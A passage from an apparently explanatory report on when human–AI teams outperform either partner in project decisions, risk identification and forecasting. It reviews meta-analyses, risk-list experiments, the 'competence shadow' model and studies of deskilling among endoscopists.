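|---|---|---|
| **Manager right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Manager wrong** | 20 | 10 |

They disagree on 30 projects. Suppose the manager leaves the agreed answers alone and settles each disagreement correctly with probability q. On average:

correct decisions = 60 + 30q

The pair beats the manager alone (70) when q is above one third, but it beats the AI alone (80) only when q is above two thirds.

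A manager who tossed a coin over every disagreement would have a q of one half, and the pair would get 75 right, five more than the manager alone and five fewer than the AI alone. The pair does better than the manager because the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so following the AI at random is better than never following it. A study that reports only that managers improved with a tool therefore can't show that they had any skill at judging when to trust it.

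The manager is less accurate overall but can still improve the score. The manager is right on 10 of the 20 cases the AI gets wrong, so settling every disagreement correctly would raise the score to 90. If the manager had been wrong on all 20, synergy would have been impossible.

The same calculation works for overrides. Each correct override adds one to the AI's 80 right answers and each mistaken override removes one, so the pair beats the AI only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Counting right answers this way assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. They seldom are in projects, which is why the threshold in the earlier review example was higher, at 80%.

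### Experiments up to June 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most risk warnings work.

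To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a small correction for sample size. They found augmentation of g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and negative synergy of g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score about 6 points more than people alone, but about 2 points less than the better of people alone and AI alone.

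The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing a gain over people alone were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the averages hide effects that went in opposite directions.

| Experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
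| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

Two tasks from an earlier study illustrate the top half of the table. Both used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, barely better than guessing, and 69% with the AI. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

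If people and the AI made their mistakes on the hotel reviews independently, and people kept their answers whenever the AI agreed, then people resolved about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly. They needed to resolve about 69% correctly to match the AI's accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it.

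A simpler explanation is that people lean towards their own opinion, which loses more right answers when the AI is the better judge. Suppose the manager in the example follows the AI in a random 30% of disagreements. The pair then gets 73 right, seven fewer than the AI alone. If the manager had 80 right answers and the AI 70, the pair would get 77, only three fewer than the manager alone. This habit could account for part of the gap between the two groups of experiments, but it can't make a pair do better than its better member. To produce the bird result, people must have been able to tell, at least some of the time, which answer was right.

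About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and about 10% came from creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In project work, deciding whether to act on a warning is a decision task, while drafting a risk register is closer to a creation task. Neither showing people the AI's confidence nor giving them an explanation significantly changed the averages.

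The AI systems in these experiments are now more than three years old, and most could not generate text or images. The results show how people used those systems, but they can't establish how well a team with a current model would perform.

### The same pattern with generative AI

More recent experiments give similar averages. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. It covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier meta-analysis. By 26 October 2026 it held 1,955 results from 420 papers. Augmentation was g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Synergy was still negative, at g = −0.20, when eight unusual experiments were left out.

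The synergy figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 results (9%), because the other experiments did not measure how the AI performed alone. So most of this research shows that generative AI helps people, but not whether people with AI do better than the AI alone.

People gained more from the AI where it outperformed them. Both augmentation and synergy were higher where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The second finding is encouraging for projects, where a tool could forecast costs while the manager checked suppliers and site conditions. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

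The automation introduces some uncertainty. An AI from a different developer rechecked samples of 30 papers and agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the final decisions to include a paper. It found no wrong numbers in the extracted results. The analysis also accepts only peer-reviewed papers. Peer review takes time, so many of the models covered are older than those managers can use today.

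### Learning when to trust the AI

Experiments typically give people little chance to learn how good the AI is. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants the right answer after each decision, and none compared people who received this feedback with people who didn't.

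The table shows their estimates with 95% credible intervals. Given the model and the data, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Conditions | Results | Synergy (g) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

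Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn whether the AI is reliable. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and someone who never learns the outcome cannot tell that it was wrong.

The evidence for a gain is much weaker than the evidence for a loss. Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly negative synergy, but the estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 results, and its interval runs from a modest loss to a medium-sized gain. The estimated difference between the two was 0.60, with an interval from 0 (no difference) to 0.94 (a very large one). The comparison is also between different studies, so researchers who gave feedback may have chosen tasks that were easier to learn. Only an experiment that assigned feedback at random could rule this out.

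idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes its application to generative AI as an open question. A chatbot could tailor explanations and feedback to each person, but people would still need to find out what was actually correct.

Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning, and feedback on project warnings is usually both delayed and noisy. So a project tool that explains its warnings but never reports how earlier ones turned out resembles the experiments with the worst synergy. Reporting how past warnings turned out across a whole department would make the tool more like the experiments with better synergy, though nobody in these experiments learned from other people's cases over several years.

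### When the AI becomes the better judge

The table below uses the 100-decision example to show what happens as the AI improves and the manager does not. It assumes that the manager always gets 70 decisions right, including half of those the AI gets wrong. The manager and the AI disagree on 30 decisions in every row.

| AI right alone | q needed to beat the manager | q needed to beat the AI | Pair's score if q is 70% | Best possible score |
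|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 33% | 67% | 81 | 90 |
| 90 | 17% | 83% | 86 | 95 |
| 96 | 7% | 93% | 89 | 98 |

If a manager keeps settling 70% of disagreements correctly, the combined score of the manager and the AI rises from 81 to 89, but it goes from one point above the AI's own score to seven points below it. Augmentation therefore grows even as synergy disappears. A department that compared its managers only with their own past performance would see the improvement but miss the loss of synergy.

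The manager would probably follow the AI more often if they knew it was right 96 times in 100. Following it every time would settle 93% of disagreements correctly and give the same results as the AI alone, so the easiest way for the manager to avoid making those results worse would be to leave every decision to the AI.

Forecasting tournaments suggest how soon this could matter for risk warnings. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the same people would have done on newer questions. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company that organises superforecasters, objects that those people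 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally make and update their forecasts as a team.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids much of this problem by using new human forecasts each season. Ten professionals, who can read and discuss each other's forecasts, compete as a team against the ten best AI systems. On a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave, so zero is a tie. The AI team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. It averaged −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only −0.26 by summer, which could easily be due to chance.

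These contests test people against AI, not people working with it. They show how high the baseline for synergy has become on short-term public questions. Projects differ from those questions in important ways. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, almost exactly tracked the prediction-market prices it was shown. A school building project has no market price to copy. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers skew towards the shortest time horizons.

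Managers also need conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI at least equal to the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. "Will the school open in September?" is a traditional question, but what the manager has to decide is much closer to the conditional question "If we pay for a second crew, how much more likely is it to open in September?" The conditional question is also harder to score, because the department sees what happened either with the second crew or without it, but not both.

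### Getting synergy when the AI is better

Much of the difficulty in these examples comes from asking the less accurate partner to settle every disagreement. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person settles any disagreement. In the example, a second manager who was right on 70% of the disagreements would bring the score to 81, just above the AI's 80. The department would need an average of 1.3 managers per decision, since 30 cases in 100 would go to the second manager.

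Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, reoffending and world events. The procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets. In five of them, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's, so the second person often repeated the first person's mistake. Similarly, two managers trained in the same department could easily overlook the same risks.

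The procedure is most likely to beat both partners when they are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Hong Kong's warning system may meet the first condition, since its developers say it is as accurate as the best human cost estimates. That does not show whether its mistakes differ from those of the officials who read its flags. In medicine, Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that AI and humans often make different mistakes, and that adding even one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the result on written cases.

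Another approach is to give people only the cases where the AI is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on judgements of whether statements were factually correct. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. When people judged only the cases in which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the combined accuracy rose to 89.3%. On these low-confidence cases, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The figures imply that people handled about one case in seven.

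A third way is to combine the two judgements with a formula that gives more weight to the more confident one. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* reports that a method of this kind outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, even on tasks where the AI was better than the person. The negative averages in the meta-analyses therefore mostly reflect what happens when a person looks at the AI's answer and then decides, and are weak evidence about whether people have anything useful to contribute.

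To use a formula, a department would need a record of managers' own forecasts, made before they saw the tool's, and enough finished projects to set the weights. Sorting cases by the AI's confidence would require a tool whose confidence was lower when it was more likely to be wrong. A model trained without any hospital projects might report high confidence in a wrong forecast for one.

### What the person stops doing

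When people judge only the cases an AI is unsure about and openly leave the rest to it, they are delegating, and it is clear who decided what. Displacement is harder to see because the AI's judgement replaces the manager's but is still recorded as the manager's own.

An AI can displace the search for risks, as when a team receives a machine-written list and stops asking what else could go wrong. Researchers can measure this by comparing the risks that teams find with and without the list. An AI can also displace skill if managers become worse at a judgement they no longer practise, which researchers can measure by testing them with the tool switched off.

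The third term, displacement, concerns the decision itself. In the original example, a manager who adopted every answer from the AI would get 80 right, ten more than when working alone. A manager who corrected five of the AI's mistakes but wrongly overruled five of its correct answers would also get 80 right. Accuracy and augmentation are the same in both cases, but only the second manager is making decisions.

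To tell them apart, a researcher needs each manager's own answer to every case and must examine the cases where it differs from the AI's. The active manager keeps their own answer in five of the ten disagreements where the AI is wrong (50%) and in five of the 20 where it is right (25%). The other manager never does. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show displacement, because someone who carefully checked a very accurate tool would also agree with it nearly every time.

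Watching how people work can show whether AI has displaced their judgement. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) sorted forecasters who had access to a language model into three styles. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own, "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it. The Automator style is a clear case of displacement. The study had only 14 three-person teams with a model, and it assigned the styles after the fact, so it can't show that a style made anyone's forecasts better or worse.

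People can slide into the first style without choosing it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists declining vigilance after many accurate outputs as one way collaboration goes wrong. The lapse does not harm the results while the tool stays accurate. But if the department then applied the tool to an unfamiliar type of project, and it was right in only 60 cases out of 100, the manager who copied it would also be right in 60, ten fewer than the manager could have got alone.

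Randomised comparisons of people, AI and the two together would catch some of these problems. Vaccaro recommends them in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, partly because organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have. But even a good comparison can mislead if people's skill has declined. Suppose that after several years with the tool the manager gets only 60 decisions right alone, while the pair still gets 80. Measured augmentation has doubled from 10 to 20, although the decisions are no better than before. To notice this, the department would need a record of how well the manager did before the tool arrived.

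## What AI-written risk lists do to a team's own search for risks

When a team is warned that a school will open late, it already knew to ask whether the project was on schedule. A risk list comes earlier and influences which questions the team asks at all. If nobody lists the risk that an inspector will reject the fire doors, nobody is assigned to check them. This error of omission is harder to notice than a green rating on a failing project because there is no rating to question.

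Language models can write a risk list in seconds. The list may stop a team from looking further because the job looks done. It may also remind people of things they would have forgotten, and so lead them to risks that neither they nor the AI would have found alone.

### Why a finished list looks complete

Psychologists have used fault trees to study incomplete lists. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Suppose a department's records show that ground conditions caused 30% of late school openings, suppliers 30%, permits 20% and all other problems 20%. If someone deletes the permits branch, the share for "all other problems" should rise to 40%. In experiments, people who see a shortened tree don't raise that share enough.

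*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by the missing branches but still didn't adjust for them completely. An experienced manager should therefore be better than a novice at sensing that an AI-written list has gaps, but could still underestimate how large they are.

The entries on an AI's list may also resemble each other. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared product ideas from students with ideas from GPT-4, and reanalysed data from three other studies. In every comparison, the AI's ideas were more alike than people's. For the product ideas, the average similarity between two ideas was 0.41 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for the students, on a scale where 1 means the same content.

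Most of the newer models they tested produced more varied ideas, and a mixture from four companies' models was about as varied as the students' ideas. Asking one model for a single idea in each of many separate conversations gave the least varied set. A manager who opens a new chat to get a second opinion from the same model may therefore get much the same list again. A pool of 1,000 AI ideas covered more of the students' ideas than a pool of 100, although some of the students' ideas were still very different from anything the AI produced.

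The models dated mostly from 2023 to early 2025, and the products were for students with less than $50 to spend. But gaps probably matter more in a risk list than in a list of products. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth for buyers' interest. A company looking for one good product can ignore the ideas it missed, but a project team can't make up for a missing risk by describing another one well.

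### How a list can prompt a wider search

An entry can be useful even if the AI has no information about the site. A general line about late deliveries might remind an engineer that the only access road closes for a festival in August.

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people to test whether AI widens a team's search. Each team listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and ways to reduce the risks. Six teams considered a chatbot companion and four considered a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half of the teams could ask an AI for hints, further ideas or help with grouping what they had written.

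Teams with the AI listed 96 risks for the chatbot, compared with 80 for teams without it. For the kidney system, the totals were 46 and 42. Differences between the people in each team could easily explain these gaps, which are about five risks per team for the chatbot and two for the kidney system. The AI made a much larger difference to the number of benefits listed for the chatbot, which was 68 with the AI and 29 without it.

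Fewer than a quarter of all the ideas came directly from the AI. If the same was true of the chatbot risks, people in the teams with AI thought of more than 72 risks themselves, compared with 80 in the teams without it. The AI made the lists longer but may not have helped people think of more risks. *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a clearer loss. Its 24 participants, who brainstormed in groups of three, contributed significantly fewer ideas of their own with generative AI than without it. The quality of the ideas did not change significantly.

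Govers and colleagues also observed that the risks people identified more often concerned whole systems and long-term effects, while the AI's mostly concerned what the model could or couldn't do. A team that replaced its own ideas with the AI's could therefore end up with a list that is just as long but covers a narrower range of risks.

The teams in these workshops had some protection against this. They usually turned to the AI when they had run out of ideas or time, and some insisted on listing their own ideas first. An earlier version of the tool had offered ideas automatically every few minutes, and participants found it intrusive. But one participant said that even with the later version, the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions under time pressure. A manager who opens a meeting by showing a finished AI-written register gives the team much less chance to think first.

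In the chatbot workshops, participants with AI also felt more confident about carrying out a risk assessment than those without it (3.8 out of 5 against 3.0). Their added confidence may have been justified, since independent raters judged their risks to be more plausible. But confidence can lead a team to stop looking for risks too soon, and the workshops did not test whether this happened.

### Three teams and one website

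*Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (Caraeni, Shick and Lan, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on risk lists in projects. It took place at Vierra Digital, a web agency with 35 to 50 staff. Three teams of six, matched for experience, each built the same web page for the same client over three two-week sprints, which are short periods of work that a team plans in advance.

One team carried out a plan made entirely by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, including the risk list. Another team planned without AI. For the mixed team, the AI drafted the tasks, forecasts and a first list of risks before each planning meeting. The team then checked the draft and held a compulsory session to add risks the AI had missed.

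During the second sprint, the client asked every team to replace an animation library (ready-made code for moving images) with a custom version. Caraeni and colleagues measured how long each team took to recover from the change.

| | AI planned alone | People planned alone | People added to the AI's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks listed before the work | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Risk capture rate | 36.4% | 78.6% | 86.7% |
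| Planning time | 0.38 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Share of work redone | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Recovery from the client's change | 6.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Total cost | $4,229 | $4,879 | $4,272 |

The capture rate is meant to measure the share of materialised risks that were already on the team's list. The client also preferred the mixed team's page, without knowing how each team had planned its work.

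One missed risk caused most of the AI-planned team's extra work. The AI had chosen a styling framework that didn't work with the components the client had specified. The people-only team listed this risk and spent 1.5 hours checking for it. The AI-planned team discovered the conflict 60% of the way through combining the parts and spent 7.2 hours fixing it. The mixed team also listed this risk, and it was the only team to identify a second one, undocumented styling rules in the client's old template. Caraeni and colleagues estimate that finding those rules early saved five to seven hours.

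The researchers call the mixed team's result synergy, meaning that people with the AI did better than either alone. They say the AI's list made the team consider kinds of risk it might have forgotten, and the rule about adding risks kept the team from treating the list as complete. Both effects are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them. A team that held the same compulsory session without an AI's list might also have found 13 risks.

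The 13 risks may also be no more than the two sources could have provided separately. Merging the AI's four risks with the people-only team's 11 would have given between 11 and 15, depending on how many appeared on both lists.

### How far to trust the result

The study had only one team for each way of planning, so one unusually careful developer could explain the two extra risks on the mixed team's list. Caraeni and colleagues ran statistical tests on the three sprints and call the results preliminary. More sprints with the same people would not show how other teams would perform.

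They also designed the mixed procedure after comparing the other two teams' results, so they already knew which problems this website had caused and which ones each approach had missed. Even if nobody told the mixed team this, the procedure may have suited this website better than it would suit another project.

The AI-planned team had no say in its plan, so its poor result shows what can happen when people are removed from planning, but not whether people defer to an AI's list when they are free to change it. In many offices, a manager would receive the AI's draft and could add to it but wouldn't have to, and no team in the experiment worked that way.

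The capture rates are less informative than they look. The AI caught 4 out of 11 risks, the people-only team 11 out of 14 and the mixed team 13 out of 15. All three built the same page, yet the total rises with the number of risks each team listed, as would happen if every listed risk counted as one that materialised. A team could then improve its rate by listing trivial risks. The number of risks missed is a better guide. The AI missed seven, the people-only team three and the mixed team two, so the AI still did much worse, but the mixed team did better than people alone by only one risk.

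Caraeni and colleagues also divide the risks into four categories and report that the AI caught none of the new or context-specific ones. The same breakdown shows the mixed team catching 100% of the risks in every category but only 86.7% overall. Those figures can't both be right unless the risks the team missed belonged to no category, so the exact figure of zero for the AI deserves little weight.

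The difference in rework depends on one incident, the styling conflict, which took 7.2 hours and made up 65% of the AI-planned team's rework. Without it, that team would have redone about 5% of its work, less than either of the other teams. The incident shows that a missed risk can cause a lot of rework, but not how often this happens.

The mixed approach cost only 1% more than planning by AI alone, according to the published figures. But they are based on a rate of $47 per hour of planning, which covers only one person. If all six members of the mixed team attended 1.8 hours of meetings, and the AI-planned team spent no extra staff time on planning, the mixed approach would have cost about 11% more. The extra cost could still be worthwhile if the mixed approach regularly prevented a day of rework.

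Anthropic has since released stronger models than Claude Sonnet 4.6. A newer one might well predict a conflict between two pieces of web software, a common problem. But no model could identify undocumented rules in a client's template without access to it. For some risks, the information an AI has access to may therefore matter more than its capability.

### Longer lists and missing context

The AI's list of only four risks is surprising, because other experiments found AI-assisted lists more comprehensive than people's. *How generative AI supports novice project managers in creative reasoning* (Battistella, 2026) describes a pilot in which master's students in engineering management acted as new project managers. The researchers assigned teams at random to write a risk register for a real-world scenario with or without AI, and independent experts assessed the results.

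The teams with AI produced more structured and comprehensive risk registers, and did especially well at identifying risks and planning how to monitor them. The teams without AI paid more attention to the project's context and to the people it affected. The AI also tended to limit originality.

The quality of the AI-assisted registers depended on how skilfully each team wrote its prompts. This may help explain the short list in the website experiment, since a manager can ask a language model for 40 risks as easily as for four. The length of an AI's list is therefore a poor measure of how many risks the model can identify. The pilot's participants were also novices, who had less experience for the AI to displace and perhaps more to gain from a structured example.

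An earlier comparison with experienced professionals found similar strengths and weaknesses. Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen (2024), in *Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?*, asked GPT-4 and 16 Finnish construction professionals to identify the risks of renovating a Helsinki health centre that would stay partly open during the work. Reviewers who didn't know that an AI had taken part gave GPT-4 8.2 out of 10 for identifying risks, against an average of 6.1 for the professionals, but they criticised its answers as impractical and too general.

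Those scores measure how good the answers looked to other professionals. The renovation was simulated, so nobody could check which risks would have occurred. A tidy, wide-ranging list can score highly and still omit a problem that would close the site for a month.

Kögel, Meile and Canos Daros (2025), in *Who's Steering Whom, and in which Direction?*, compared how 37 top managers and an AI responded to the same project decision cases. They found systematic differences that could send projects in different directions. If a board started from the AI's answer, it might never discuss some points its members would have raised. The study doesn't show that this happens, because it didn't test managers who had seen the AI's answers.

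### Tests on safety hazards

Safety engineers also have to anticipate what could go wrong, and they keep detailed records of their conclusions. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 such records from the car industry and used 1,000 of them to test nine recent models, including GPT-5.5. In every case, a car produced driving force when it shouldn't have, but the road, weather, speeds and nearby traffic varied. The models had to describe the dangerous event and then rate the risk.

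The models were almost perfect at naming the people in danger. They were much worse at explaining how the danger would arise in the particular setting. Even the best model scored only 0.20 out of 1 on this task. In one example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle that had been 33 metres ahead, while the model described a car on a straight road hitting the vehicle in front. The model's description was plausible but left out the slope and the distance, which affect whether a driver could avoid the crash.

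A second AI model gave these scores by comparing each answer with the engineers' text. Its scores closely matched experts' scores on a sample, but it could have marked down a sensible description that differed from the engineers' own. The published summary of the downhill case doesn't mention a slope, so the model may not have had that detail.

Rating the risk was also difficult. The best model scored 0.26 on a measure that weights rare and common safety classes equally, where a perfect score is 1. A few simple rules based on facts such as speed and road type scored 0.17, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

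Of the cases that engineers had placed in a class with special safety requirements, the models wrongly placed 14.9% in the lowest class, which has no such requirements. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised that share to 41.0%. A project manager shouldn't assume that a low rating is safer to accept because it comes with a detailed explanation. However, these tests covered only one kind of car fault, and the engineers rated the risks under rules that have no close equivalent in most project registers.

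Earlier tests of AI hazard analysis also had mixed results. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites three. In one, 64% of a language model's responses contained useful information. In another, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that four models generated were valid. In the third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT identified. All three tests evaluated the AI's output but did not measure what engineers stopped looking for after reading it.

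### The competence shadow

Siddique's "competence shadow" is a theory about that missing part. The shadow consists of the hazards that people fail to consider because they began with an AI's analysis. Siddique proposes four causes and gives each a number for how much of a person's ability to find further hazards remains:

- The AI's list shapes the person's idea of what counts as a hazard (0.8).
- The person spends most of the time checking listed hazards, which leaves 30% for finding new ones (0.3).
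- The person drops some of their own findings because the AI didn't list them (0.7).
- Managers shorten the schedule because the AI worked so quickly (0.6).

Multiplying the four numbers gives about 0.10, so the person keeps only a tenth of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. If A is the share of hazards the AI finds and H is the share the person would find alone, then:

share found together = A + (1 − A) × 0.10 × H

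Siddique assumes that, working alone, the AI finds 65% of hazards and the person finds 85%. The AI's list therefore misses 35% of hazards, and a person given that list finds about 3 of those 35 percentage points. Together they find 68%, compared with the 85% the person would have found alone.

The same approach gives different results for other ways of dividing the work.

| Way of working | Hazards found |
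|---|---|
| One person alone | 85% |
| The AI writes a list, then a person reviews it | 68% |
| People do the analysis and the AI handles the paperwork | 84% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then merge their lists | 88% |
| A person writes a list, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

None of these percentages was measured. Siddique calls the inputs illustrative and asks for experiments to measure them. Research on automation bias supports the idea that people search less after seeing a machine's answer, but it doesn't show that they lose nine tenths of their ability to find new hazards. The website experiment's rule that people must add risks the AI had missed was aimed at the habit of spending most of the time on checking. If the rule worked, the loss for the mixed team would have been much smaller.

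Some of the results also depend on choices that the table doesn't show. The 88% comes almost entirely from using three people, because the same formula gives nearly the same result without the AI. Siddique also states that reviewing an AI's list does no harm once the AI alone finds 74% of hazards, but the threshold from the formula is about 84%, almost as high as the person's own 85%.

A better AI would make the order of work less important. The model predicts that if the AI found 90% of hazards, a person reviewing its list would bring the total to 91%, while a person who searched first and then asked the AI for gaps would reach 92%. This weakens Siddique's argument that how people use an AI matters more than how capable it is, at least for tools that outperform the people using them.

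The 68% for reviewing the AI's list also assumes the shorter schedule, while the 90% for writing a list first assumes that the person has all the time they need. If the same cut in time reduced the share of risks the person found before seeing the AI's list from 85% to 51%, the AI's additions would bring the total to only 67%, slightly below the 68%. In this model, writing their own list first helps people only if their managers don't use the AI's speed as a reason to shorten the work.

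## How long use of AI affects managers' skill and role

A team can make better decisions with a tool while its members become worse at making them unaided, which is displacement of skill. Experienced managers may lose an ability through lack of practice, which researchers call deskilling, and new managers may never acquire it.

### Bainbridge's argument

The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation", a paper about the operators of industrial plants. Her argument has four steps:

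1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which are mostly the routine ones.
2. The operator keeps the tasks that designers couldn't automate, and also has to watch the machine and step in when it fails.
3. People keep a skill by using it, and operators used theirs mostly on routine tasks.
4. Operators therefore face the rare, difficult cases with less practice than they had before automation.

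Bainbridge concluded that automation can increase the need for training, especially when the machine works so well that operators seldom step in. She added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned to run it by hand, so the loss of skill might not show until a later generation took over.

If a manager makes 40 cost forecasts a year and a tool takes over the 36 routine ones, the manager is left with the four hard ones. A successor who started with the tool would make 20 forecasts in five years instead of 200.

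The third step fits projects less well than industrial plants. An operator who opens a valve sees the pressure change within minutes, but feedback on a project forecast is slow, so managers may have learned less from routine forecasts and have less skill to lose. However, preparing a forecast also makes managers find out how the project is going, and those who stop doing it could lose touch within weeks.

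### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. They switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

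In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%. A hospital that compared days with and without AI would see a gain of 2.9 percentage points. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' own rate before they started using it, although that difference could be due to chance. A department that tested its warning tool by switching it off for some projects could similarly overestimate the tool's benefit, because its managers' unaided forecasts might already have got worse.

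The AI may not have caused the fall, since other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload could explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean.

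Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a lapse of attention, which might end if the doctors stopped using AI permanently.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after AI assistance is removed. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

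| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but three of those with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last phase. With the same mix of doctors as in that phase, the rate before AI would have been about 36%.

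Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, but their study can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The AI also hadn't improved these doctors' results, so they may have paid little attention to it and never come to rely on it.

Direct evidence of deskilling is scarce even in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found it in only one study, the Polish one. Managers whose software stays on all year are closer to the situation of the Polish doctors, who were still using AI on other days.

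### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning a new skill. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

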